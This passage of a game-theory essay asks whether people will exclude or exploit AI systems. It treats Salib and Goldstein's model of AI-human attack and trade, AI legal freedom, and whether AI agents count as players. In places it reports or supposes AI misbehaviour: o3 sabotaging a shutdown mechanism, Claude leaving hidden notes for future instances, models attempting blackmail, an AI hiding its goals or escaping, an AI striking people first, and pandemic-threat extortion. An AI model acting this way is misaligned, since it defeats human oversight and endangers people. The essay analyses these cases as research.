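Farrell and Maskin's 1989 point about renegotiation applies here, because shunning an includer also hurts the shunner. In the three-player game, Ben's payoff falls from 5.9 to 3.9 a round if he stops cooperating with Ann, so he would rather forgive her.

Eric van Damme's answer for the prisoner's dilemma, given in the same year, is to make the offender do penance. If Ann defects, she must then cooperate for a while as Ben defects on her, after which both cooperate again. Ben gets 5 instead of 3 during the penance, so he has no wish to let her off. Ann accepts because refusing would only delay the return to cooperation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, one round of penance deters defection if δ is at least 2/3, whereas permanent retaliation requires only 1/2.

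People could use penance to enforce exclusion. Suppose Ann's penance is to go back to paying the AI 1.1 and let Ben defect on her for two rounds. If we ignore the possibility that she cheats the AI, this works when δ is at least about 0.84. The permanent punishment needed 0.775, so the safer threat requires somewhat more patience.

Harbaugh and To note that no strategy comparable to penance exists in a trust game like theirs, where only one side can cheat and the fair split is fixed. They instead assume a small chance that a firm permanently loses the ability to treat people fairly. Cheating is then a sign that this has happened, and nobody wants to forgive a firm that will only cheat again. Exclusion could be protected in the same way if people took fair dealing with AI as evidence that someone would let other people down.

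Even so, penance only stops Ann and Ben from cancelling the punishment and carrying on with exclusion as before, not from giving up exclusion altogether. When an exploited AI produces only 4, Ben would get 7.9 a round during Ann's two rounds of penance and 5.9 a round afterward. He would prefer the permanent 7 a round he would get if they both included the AI. Farrell and Maskin also proposed a stricter test, under which an arrangement fails if everyone would prefer to move to another one whose punishments they wouldn't all agree to cancel. Exclusion fails this test if it reduces output but passes if it doesn't, because Ann and Ben then get 8.9 each from exploiting the AI and have no reason to stop.

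Two people can easily make such an agreement. In a large society, everyone else would still shun a pair who privately agreed to include AI systems, and might also shun anyone who forgave them. Wasteful exclusion is therefore most secure where many people depend on each other and cannot coordinate a change. A government that could change the rules for everyone at once would make it much less secure.

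## The case that people who deal fairly with AI will spread

An arrangement that excludes AI can also fail without everyone changing it together. If a few people who include AI systems earn more than the excluders around them, others may copy them. Game theorists call this invasion, when a rare strategy spreads because it earns more than the common one. Nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium alone, so a lone includer fails wherever exclusion is an equilibrium, but a group might succeed.

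### How a small group can change a population

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod, working partly with the biologist William Hamilton, studied how cooperation could begin among people who always defect. In this work, newcomers play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.9 chance of another round, two defectors each get 1 a round, or 10 in total on average. A reciprocator who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 9 in total, so a lone reciprocator does slightly worse than the defectors. But two reciprocators who meet each get 3 a round, or 30 in total.

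Let p be the share of the newcomers' meetings that are with each other. On average they get 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 1/21 (just under 5%). The defectors also gain whenever they exploit a newcomer, but newcomers are so rare at the start that this hardly raises the defectors' average.

With these payoffs, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). It is 20% when δ is 0.5 and approaches zero as δ approaches 1, because a reciprocator who meets a defector loses out only in the first round.

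If people met at random, a few newcomers in a large population would almost never meet each other. The argument therefore needs assortment, meaning that people with the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance. Assortment can come from living near each other, working in the same trade, or being free to leave a partner. In the model in *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025), players who stay with cooperators and leave defectors end up mostly with each other, while defectors looking for a new partner mostly find other defectors.

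Axelrod also found that clustering can help reciprocators invade a population of defectors, but not the reverse. If a single defector can't invade a population of reciprocators, a cluster of defectors can't either, because defectors do worse with each other than reciprocators do. If includers were like reciprocators and excluders were like defectors, exclusion would be fragile and inclusion secure.

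### Why exclusion is harder to invade than defection

Excluders differ from Axelrod's defectors because they cooperate with one another, and an includer loses that cooperation.

Consider the case in which an exploited AI produces 4. Suppose that each person deals with the AI and meets one other person in every round, and that excluders recognise includers and shun them. An excluder gets 5.9 a round. An includer gets 5 in a round with an excluder and 7 in a round with another includer, so includers earn more if

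5 + 2p > 5.9,

which requires p to be above 45%. In general, an includer gains g in every round and loses L in the share 1 − p of rounds spent with excluders. Includers therefore spread if p is greater than 1 − g/L.

That is about nine times the clustering that reciprocators need among defectors, and it doesn't fall when players are more patient. A defector can hurt a reciprocator only once, but an excluder withholds something worth 2 in every round they meet.

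The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If an exploited AI produced 3.5 instead of 4, g would be 1.6 and includers would need only 20% of their meetings to be with each other. If excluders recognised only half of the includers they met, a lone includer would lose 1 a round on average and gain 1.1, so inclusion could spread without clustering. But if everyone met ten people a round instead of one, L would be 20 and the threshold would rise to 94.5%, so includers would need something close to a separate society.

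Shunning may help bring includers together. When an excluder refuses to deal with an includer, the includer can look for someone else, and the people most willing to deal are other includers. As includers become more common, excluders who shun them also lose more cooperation, so if includers can spread while they are rare, they can spread more easily later.

This argument depends on includers cooperating with each other. In Pęski and Szentes's model they mostly wouldn't, because people with a tainted reputation avoid each other to repair it. That is plausible for someone who has hired an AI system once and can easily go back to excluding them, but less plausible for a firm that runs on long-term contracts with AI systems, which would have to give up those contracts before it could recover its standing.

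### When clusters of exploiters can invade

Axelrod's one-way result holds because no group of people who share a strategy can get more from each other than reciprocators do. This is true of includers only when g is positive. For example, if an exploited AI produces 7, exploiters who cooperate with each other get 8.9 each, while includers get 7.

If everyone else in this second case includes AI systems and shuns exploiters, a lone exploiter gets 6.9 a round, slightly less than an includer's 7. If a share p of exploiters' meetings are with each other, they get 6.9 + 2p, which is more than 7 once p is above 5%. This assumes, as before, that AI systems accept an exploiter's wage of 1.1.

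| | Exploited AI produces 4 | Exploited AI produces 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with each other that includers need to invade exclusion | More than 45% | No share is enough |
| Meetings with each other that exploiters need to invade inclusion | No share is enough | More than 5% |

Clustering therefore favours whichever arrangement gives people more when they all adopt it. It helps AI systems only if people gain by treating them well. A small group that quietly exploited productive AI systems, and whose members stayed on good terms with each other, could undo widespread fair dealing about as easily as Axelrod's reciprocators could undo widespread defection.

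### Competition between firms and between countries

Becker's 1957 argument about discrimination does not depend on clusters. An employer who dislikes a group of workers behaves as though they cost more than their wage. If enough employers do this, the group's wages fall below those of equally productive workers. An unprejudiced employer can then hire them for less, undercut the others and expand. In the terms used here, L is zero, so anyone who stands to gain by hiring the workers will do so even if no one else does. The boycotts described in the previous section counter this argument by making L positive.

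Some firms would face little of that threat. A firm that sells parts to other firms, or sells through a large marketplace, may have customers who don't know or care how it treats AI systems. If secure terms raise its return on each deal from 2.9 to 4, it earns 38% more than its rivals on that part of its business and can use the money to grow.

Becker's argument works better against refusing to deal with AI than against exploiting it. A firm that refuses gets nothing from AI, and a competitor can beat it by hiring AI systems on any terms that leave a profit, including a wage of 1.1, so competition would replace refusal with exploitation. Competition would lead to fair dealing only if secure terms raised output enough to cover their cost, or if firms bid against each other for the AI's work. Bidding raises the wage only if the AI is scarce and can leave one firm for another. In the worked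 example, the AI can serve Ann and Ben at the same time, so neither has a reason to outbid the other.

Countries are natural clusters. If one country adopted the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, its residents could all offer secure terms from the same date, and in most large countries people do most of their business with each other. If 80% of their business were domestic, that would be well above the 45% threshold but short of the 94.5% needed when human dealings matter ten times as much. A small trading country whose neighbours threatened to cut it off might therefore not dare to adopt these rights first.

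If the country prospered, firms might move there and other governments might copy its laws. But competition between countries would work against AI systems if exploiting them were more profitable. If a country let its residents exploit AI systems that produce 7, its residents would gain an extra 1.9 on each deal, and countries with fairer laws would have to restrict trade with it or lose firms to it.

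### How the will to enforce can fade

Axelrod's work suggested that reciprocity would be safe once it was common. Boyd and Lorberbaum argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that no strategy is safe in this sense if players don't randomise.

The difficulty comes from facing two kinds of newcomer at once. Bendor and Swistak (2001) retell Boyd and Lorberbaum's example in *The Evolution of Norms*. Everyone plays tit for tat, so everyone cooperates and nobody has to retaliate. Then some people become more lenient and would retaliate only after two defections in a row. Nobody can tell them apart from the rest, and they earn the same.

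Then a few suspicious players arrive, who defect in the first round and copy their partner afterward. A tit-for-tat player retaliates, the suspicious player retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defections for the rest of the game. A lenient player ignores the first defection, and both cooperate from then on. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the lenient player gets 27 from a suspicious partner, while the tit-for-tat player gets only about 23.7 because it punished the first defection. If people copy whoever did best, the lenient strategy takes over.

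Exclusion has the same weakness when it relies on enforcement. Some excluders might pay the AI 1.1 like everyone else but not shun includers. As long as nobody includes AI, these tolerant excluders look like enforcers and earn the same, so their numbers can rise by chance. If an exploited AI produces 4, a lone includer earns 5 in a round with an enforcer and 7 in a round with a tolerant excluder. Once tolerant excluders make up more than 45% of the population, includers earn more than excluders without needing to find each other.

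A stricter norm might prevent this. Bendor and Swistak prove that a fixed strategy can be stable under every process in which more successful strategies grow faster only if it takes account of how people treat third parties, not just how a partner has treated oneself. Their example of a stable strategy divides people into friends and foes. Everyone starts as a friend and remains one only by cooperating with all friends and defecting on all foes. If people used this strategy to exclude AI, anyone who kept cooperating with an includer would become a foe too. Like social colour, the strategy avoids an endless series of rules about punishing non-punishers.

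The friend-or-foe rule protects exclusion well when few people are tolerant, but makes it more fragile when many are. The rule doesn't expose tolerant people until an includer appears, and by then there may be many of them. Enforcers must then shun them all and lose the gains from dealing with them. In a group where everyone deals with everyone, an includer would earn more than an enforcer as soon as tolerant excluders made up 22.5% of the group. That is half the share needed when enforcers leave tolerant people alone.

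Bendor and Swistak also find that wasteful norms can be stable, but that efficient ones are more stable and groups tend to drift towards them in the long run. This is mildly encouraging for AI systems when exploiting them lowers output. But people copy the strategies that benefit people, so if exploitation doesn't lower output, the same drift would probably favour it.

### Why no arrangement is safe forever

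The two-step pattern is very general. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar games, every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion if another round is likely enough. In an indirect invasion, a variant that does equally well can spread by chance and then give another strategy an advantage.

Tit for tat can be displaced in this way. People who always cooperate do as well among tit-for-tat players as those players do themselves, so they may become common. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population. General defection can also be displaced, because suspicious players, who defect first and then copy, do as well among defectors as anyone. Once they exceed about 10% of the population, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then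 copies can invade, because suspicious players cooperate with that player from the second round on.

García and van Veelen (2018) simulate this process in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each strategy is a program of any length, and small random changes to the programs keep producing new strategies. More successful programs leave more copies in the next generation. Large populations spend nearly all their time at equilibria, as the folk theorem would suggest, but they keep moving from one to another. Indirect invasions account for more than 80% of these moves when the population is above 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000. More sophisticated strategies would not stop the cycling, even among very capable players, because the paper's result covers every deterministic strategy, including those no computer could run.

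Assortment affects both whether cooperation can get started and how much of the time a population spends cooperating, even though no single equilibrium is permanent. In simulations reported in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012), defection was substantially more common than cooperation when players met at random. Adding a small amount of assortment produced high levels of cooperation, sustained by players who cooperate conditionally.

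These results count against the claim that exclusion can last indefinitely, in the sense that nothing could ever dislodge it, and equally against the idea that inclusion, once achieved, would be permanent. But they show only that a way out exists, and a population could take a very long time to find it. They also don't hold under all conditions. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd shows that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, certain strategies can be stable, including unconditional defection. If people occasionally include an AI by accident, enforcers regularly have someone to punish, and others can notice which excluders tolerate inclusion.

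Some ways of ending exclusion are also much harder than others. When an exploited AI produces 4, exclusion can end once 45% of people stop caring whether others include AI. When it produces 7, such indifference isn't enough, because an includer loses 1.9 a round even if nobody objects. Exclusion could still end if enough exploiters were secretly ready to include AI and shun other exploiters as soon as they saw someone else do it. With one human meeting a round, more than 97.5% of people would have to be ready to switch for includers to come out ahead. With ten, about 55% would be enough. Inclusion is much less stable in the same case, since with one meeting a round, exploiters could start to spread once only 5% of includers had stopped shunning them.

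## The case that bargaining power decides

In the models so far, whether exclusion lasts depends on how people treat one another, and the AI does little except work or idle. Another view is that exclusion lasts as long as the excluded are weak. On this view, people will offer AI systems better terms out of self-interest once those systems can walk away from bad terms or leave people worse off for imposing them.

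### Morality among those who gain from it

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Cook (2015) explains in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Gauthier starts from people who only want to satisfy their own preferences. In a perfect market they would need no morality, because each person's pursuit of gain would already make everyone as well off as they could be. In other situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, they often do better if they all limit their pursuit of gain. Gauthier argues that it is rational to accept such limits, but only towards others who accept them too, and only when everyone gains.

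Gauthier measures each party's concession as the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up. The parties bargain over the terms and choose those that keep the largest concession as small as possible. In the worked example, Ann and the AI can produce a joint gain of 3 a round. Each could gain at most the full 3, so each gives up half, and the wage is 2.5. If the AI had nothing to offer, there would be no gain to divide, and no rule would restrain Ann.

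Gauthier adds a condition, the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off. He argues that people who accept terms out of desperation comply only under threat, so such terms are unstable and take many resources to uphold. But exploitation doesn't always need threats. At a wage of 1.1, for example, the AI works because it gains 0.1 by doing so. It is also unclear how the proviso applies to an AI that exists only because people built it.

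### What an outside option changes

Suppose the AI can earn 1 a round elsewhere whenever it isn't working for Ann, and nobody can stop it. Its minmax payoff then rises from 0 to 1. It will no longer work for less than 2, which covers its cost of 1 and the 1 it gives up, so every equilibrium with a wage between 1 and 2 disappears. Under Gauthier's bargain, the wage would rise from 2.5 to 3.

A good outside option for the AI also makes exclusion harder to enforce. If an exploited AI produces 4 and an exploiter must now pay it 2.1, Ann gets 1.9 from exploiting it. She still gets 4 from secure terms, so g rises from 1.1 to 2.1, which is more than Ben can take from her by shunning her.

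Without binding terms, though, a better outside option can prevent trade. Ann's promise to pay is credible only up to a wage of 4δ, which is 2.4 when δ is 0.6. An AI that could earn 1.5 elsewhere needs at least 2.5, so it won't work for her, even though they could share a gain of 1.5.

An outside option raises an AI's minmax payoff only if the AI could keep it even if everyone else acted against it. Computing power that the AI securely controls counts, but a job with another employer doesn't if people could agree not to hire the AI. Refusing to work can even leave an AI worse off, because its owner can delete or retrain it. If refusing lowers an AI's payoff by 2, its minmax payoff is −2, and it may work for no wage because working unpaid lowers its payoff by only 1.

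The power to do harm would instead lower Ann's minmax payoff. If the AI could sabotage her business, arrangements more favourable to the AI would become possible, but a wage of 1.1 could still be an equilibrium. To get better terms this way, the AI would have to convince Ann that it would carry out the threat.

### A game of attack and exploitation

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems that might fight people for control. They think current law encourages such a fight. If a company's goals overlap by 40% with its current AI's and would overlap by 80% with a successor's, the company has reason to replace the AI. The AI has reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but the AI could retaliate against anyone who might take the company's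 side.

Their basic game has two players, people and AI. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

An attack by people could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Each side aims for a permanent victory, because a surviving opponent could strike back. The payoffs reflect the assumptions that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that it is better to strike than be struck. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

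Salib and Goldstein then suppose that the law gives AI systems some basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, but still lets owners make them work for human goals. People choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. If people exploit the AI and it obeys, its payoff is 1500 and theirs is 3500.

This is the only equilibrium of the new game. The AI would get only 1000 by rebelling, and people would get only 3000 by leaving it alone. The AI gets 1500, just 500 more than it could secure by fighting, so its power protects it from the worst treatment but doesn't get it good terms. People would also do worse by treating the AI more kindly, because if they stopped exploiting it, it would do best to attack and take 5000 instead of 3000.

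A small change in the payoffs removes this equilibrium. People must give the AI more than 1000 to stop it from rebelling, and must keep more than 3000 themselves to prefer exploiting it. If both amounts come out of what a lone attacker would win, that payoff must be more than 4000. Salib and Goldstein show that when it is 3999, no division works and both sides attack again.

That result assumes that an obedient AI's work adds nothing to the total. If it added 500, people could give the AI 1250 and keep 3249, and exploitation would be an equilibrium again. Salib and Goldstein have another reason to doubt that basic protections would keep the peace. Every improvement in the AI's treatment requires people to give something up, so the AI may expect them to reverse the improvement later.

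### When trade is worth more than attack

Salib and Goldstein propose the contract rights described earlier as a solution. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. The two sides can then make another deal, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking when the other side doesn't.

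They leave out discounting, saying it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That holds only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 rounds. At 0.999, trade never overtakes attack, because even endless trade is worth only 3000.

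How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they make one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 means that a payoff a year away counts about 80% as much as one today, which doesn't take much patience. If they make one a month, a year's delay can reduce a payoff's value by at most 0.7%. If δ is instead the chance of another deal after each one, the two sides must expect about 1,667 deals.

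The model also makes attack look worse by leaving an attacker with 5000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. This matters in the three-round version in the paper's appendix, where trade yields 4 a round and a lone attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total. Three rounds of trade yield 12, so both sides keep trading. If an attacker could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18.

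It seems more realistic that an attacker would keep its earnings from past trade. Those earnings then do nothing to deter an attack, and peace lasts only if each side always expects enough future trade to make it worthwhile. The gain from attacking may also grow, since trade creates more wealth to seize.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than 5000, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 5500, an AI that is unsure about people's intentions should trade only if it thinks they are at least 67% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 9000, 20% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore expect peace when the gains from trade are large, and think that law could help each side to expect the other to be peaceful.

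Peace doesn't require an equal division either. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side gets 3 of the 6 that a deal produces. But if δ is 0.9999, the AI prefers trading to a lone attack as long as it gets more than 0.5 a round, so people could keep nearly 5.5. A patient AI has more to lose from ending the relationship and might accept worse terms to preserve it.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, varies the basic game by assuming that the two sides already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, each side gets 3500 from peace. People would get 3000 by attacking a peaceful AI, but the AI would get 4000 by attacking peaceful people, because it could keep running much of what it seized. People would therefore no longer attack a peaceful AI, but the AI would still attack peaceful people. People expect this, so both attack. With deep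 dependence, each side gets 4000 from peace, while attacking a peaceful opponent would get people 2000 and the AI 3000. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too.

### How strong the AI is and what people can sell it

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make a difference only for AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without offering them anything, and much stronger systems could defeat people with little loss or risk.

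They illustrate the middle of the range with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. The same arithmetic shows how terms could change with power. An AI with a 5% chance of winning can expect only 4% from war, and people might offer it little more. An AI with a 90% chance would insist on at least 72%.

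The gains from trade must also last. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually do every economically valuable task better than people, but they argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it.

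An AI could have similar reasons to hire people if it is short of something that people don't need. If it lacks computer chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, which frees its chips for more valuable work. If it lacks energy, it may prefer to use for itself the energy that keeps people alive. People's bargaining position would then depend less on their skills than on which resource the AI lacked.

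All these calculations treat people as a single player. One person who exploits an AI keeps the whole gain but bears only a tiny part of any added risk of war. People as a group could therefore have good reason to include AI systems even though each person would still gain by exploiting one. They would need laws, or the shunning described earlier, to align individual incentives with the group's.

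AI systems may not act as one player either. If many compete for the same work, others can undercut any system that holds out for better pay, though Salib and Goldstein think copies with identical goals might coordinate well enough to count as a single player. Developers might also try to build systems that accept poor terms.

### Striking a rising party early

If people expect AI systems to become much stronger, they may prefer to attack now. Suppose again that war destroys 20% of resources, and that the AI's chance of winning is 10% now but will later be 90%. By attacking now, people can expect 72% of today's resources. If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 72%, leaving people with 28% at most. Unless total resources grow, people do better by attacking. The AI could promise to accept a smaller share later, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

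Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens. They argue that contract rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer, but whether this works depends on how much richer they become. In this example, if we ignore what people earn in the meantime, the total must grow to about 2.6 times its present size for them to gain by waiting. If the AI later left them only the 8% they could then expect from war, the total would have to grow ninefold.

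An AI has the same incentive to strike early if it expects people to get better at controlling it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore limit sudden changes in power. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities fully private. They also suggest that people keep some ability to make conflict damaging to AI systems. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

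They would grant contract rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. People could make more by exploiting weak systems, so giving up that gain would be a believable sign that they intended to keep trading. This reasoning gives people a reason to include some weak AI systems, but only because those systems, or their successors, may become strong. It gives them no reason to include a system they expect to stay weak.

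### Legal freedom and the temptation to cheat

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal and argues for giving legal freedoms to AI systems that are too weak to take over the world. A system whose goals differ from ours, and which people can shut down or modify at will, has good reason to hide those goals or try to escape. People then watch it more closely, and it looks for better ways to deceive them. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. Barnett thinks people would lose little by granting these freedoms if AI systems turned out to share human goals, since the systems could give their income away. He would still keep some controls on them.

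One commenter objects that an AI will look for ways to cross any line between it and something it wants, and that letting AI systems own property would not stop a system that could also gain by stealing. Barnett replies that people also want different things and mostly live together peacefully. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not just because their values differ. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted as many paperclips as possible would usually do better to buy or make them than to steal them and risk being shut down.

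The commenter answers that most people strongly want to fit in and rarely search hard for ways to cheat, which may not be true of AI systems. Bargaining could also turn into extortion. The commenter imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly causing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. People might pay it not to, but it or another AI could then repeat the threat.

Legal freedoms give an AI something to lose, and a system that owns nothing can't be fined, but the penalty may still be too small to deter it. If the AI in the commenter's example lost all its wealth when caught, it would still have a 60% chance of doubling it, so on average it would end up with 20% more than it started with. Confiscation alone would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50%. Barnett's argument is strongest for AI systems that have profitable honest work and little chance of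 causing harm undetected, while the commenter's applies most to systems whose power comes mainly from the harm they could do.

### Those who have no power

Gauthier largely accepts that contractarianism may leave out those who have nothing to offer. According to Cook, he thinks that when this conflicts with our moral convictions, we should doubt the convictions. On this view, an AI system's capacity to suffer would gain it nothing unless it could also offer something or walk away.

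The philosopher Christopher Morris has suggested that such a theory could protect the powerless if enough people care about them and refuse to cooperate with anyone who treats them badly. Shunning people who exploit AI relies on the same mechanism. Cook objects that this leaves the powerless dependent on other people's concern, and that those who care must be altruistic enough to give up profitable dealings.

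Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, offers a reply that doesn't rely on altruism. He counts people as vulnerable if they are "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the ..." (quoted in Sugden 2021, *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*). According to Cook, Vanderschraaf argues that everyone can sometimes help others and sometimes needs help, so self-interested people can support a practice in which someone receives help without giving anything in return at the time.

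An example shows how such a practice could cover people who never contribute. Suppose helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Able people can give help in 60% of rounds and need it in the other 40%, and a third of all those who need help can never give any. Everyone helps whoever they meet in need, except people who have refused to help someone in good standing. An able person then gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 a round on average. Refusing to help saves 1 now and loses 0.6 in every later round, so able people keep helping if δ is at least 0.625. The punishment is credible because turning an offender away also saves 1.

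In this equilibrium the vulnerable get 3 a round, although they have no bargaining power and their minmax payoff is 0. A party's power sets the least it can get in a repeated game, but other people's expectations can raise its payoff far above that minimum.

There is also an equilibrium in which able people help only each other and the vulnerable get nothing. The able then get 0.8 a round instead of 0.6, and need a δ of only about 0.56 to sustain the arrangement. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable from the objection that it doesn't guarantee their protection. A proof that protection is possible answers only the first.

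An AI system that does useful work isn't vulnerable in Vanderschraaf's sense, because it contributes a great deal, but it may be unable to keep any of what it produces. People could protect it in the same way, by refusing help to anyone who exploits it. Because people sometimes need help themselves, they have a reason to practice some form of mutual aid. But that practice could just as easily cover only human beings.

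## The case that AI systems are not players in the required sense

The folk theorem is about players, which have their own payoffs and can respond in ways that others must take into account. A tractor is not a player, so game theory isn't needed to explain why farmers don't pay tractors. If AI systems are more like tractors than like people, the theorem has little bearing on them. People could still enforce rules about AI on one another, but the AI systems would have no influence on those rules.

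To play a repeated game with people, an AI system needs fairly stable preferences and some memory of past dealings. It also needs an identity that others can recognise later, a stake in the future and the ability to withhold cooperation. The AI agents in use in 2026 meet these conditions only in part.

### Stable preferences

In some experiments, language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility, much like the agents in economics textbooks. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt that this justifies treating AI agents like people in economic models, partly because other researchers dispute that language models' preferences are stable.

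In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With such a shift, an AI that works for a payoff of just over 1 in one task might need a payoff of nearly 2.5 in another. More capable models may not be more consistent, since the most capable of the five changed its rankings of countries the most between tasks.

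Choices about the future can be even less consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how 30 models choose between sooner and later rewards. Some often changed their answer when the two options were reversed, especially for delays of one to five years. This inconsistency makes it hard to assign those models a discount factor.

People are inconsistent too, as *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out, but game theorists still model them as players. A stable broad ranking of outcomes is probably enough for a simple threat, such as refusing to work for someone who didn't pay. More exact bargains would require more consistency, which developers might achieve by training for it or by keeping an agent in a single role.

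### Memory and identity

An AI can respond to being cheated only if it finds out and remembers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes long-running agents that remember past interactions from one-off exchanges that the agent does not remember. Even a long-running agent may depend on its operator to preserve its memory. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

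Shared records could substitute for memory, as credit ratings do among people, but only if nobody can easily falsify them. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, though it sometimes survives if they last for a moderate time.

Copying can also make it hard to tell how many players there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask how many agents there are. They think the answer depends on goals, and illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, one can take the blame while the other carries on, so deterring them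 requires punishing both. Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins, and their behaviour may not reveal which.

People also need to be able to punish an AI that cheats them, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agents can currently create copies without registration. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a good reputation brings an agent more business but also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles 100 a round and can either earn a fee of 10 or steal 60. Stealing gains it an extra 50 at once. If it can easily return under a new name and quickly rebuild its reputation, it has little to lose. Forfeiting a deposit of 50 would cancel that gain, although tying up money in deposits makes honest work less profitable.

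Arbel and colleagues propose a lasting identity called an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and would act only through a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste its money and computing power. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes another possible rule, under which each copy of an agent inherits its source's commitments and any copy can fulfil them for all, so an agent could not escape a promise by copying itself.

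### A stake in the future

Deletion may not matter to an agent that wants something to happen in the world and expects its copies to keep working towards it. Such an agent could have a discount factor above zero even if its user will delete it after one task.

There is some evidence that models distinguish between these cases. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they had no other copies and would never run again.

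In the worked example, only Ann needs to be patient. She must also expect that if she cheats, this AI or later ones that know she cheated will refuse to work for her. The AI's patience matters much more in Salib and Goldstein's game of attack.

Property would give AI systems more to lose, and a promise to preserve them might too. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its retired models. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will reassure an AI only if what Anthropic keeps has the same goals as the AI. A particular conversation or group of agents might have goals that the weights alone don't preserve.

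### The ability to refuse

Current models refuse some requests, but mostly because developers trained them to avoid harm, not as a way to get better terms. The user can also stop an agent at any time. Some models have resisted shutdown or attempted blackmail in tests, so they can act against the people in charge of them. But Ann has reason to pay only if the AI works when she pays and stops when she doesn't. An AI could more easily threaten to stop if it had a legal right to do so, or computing power its user couldn't take away.

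### Building an AI that accepts poor terms

Future AI systems could meet all these conditions and still be easy to exploit, because developers influence the systems' preferences. A developer could try to build an AI that works just as well on poor terms as on good ones.

Hadfield and Koh contrast designing AI agents with employing people. Most people dislike work, so firms have to monitor them and give them incentives. Developers may be able to design an AI's rewards so that it doesn't want to shirk. More generally, an employer has limited ability to change what a human agent wants, but people can in principle choose an AI's preferences quite freely.

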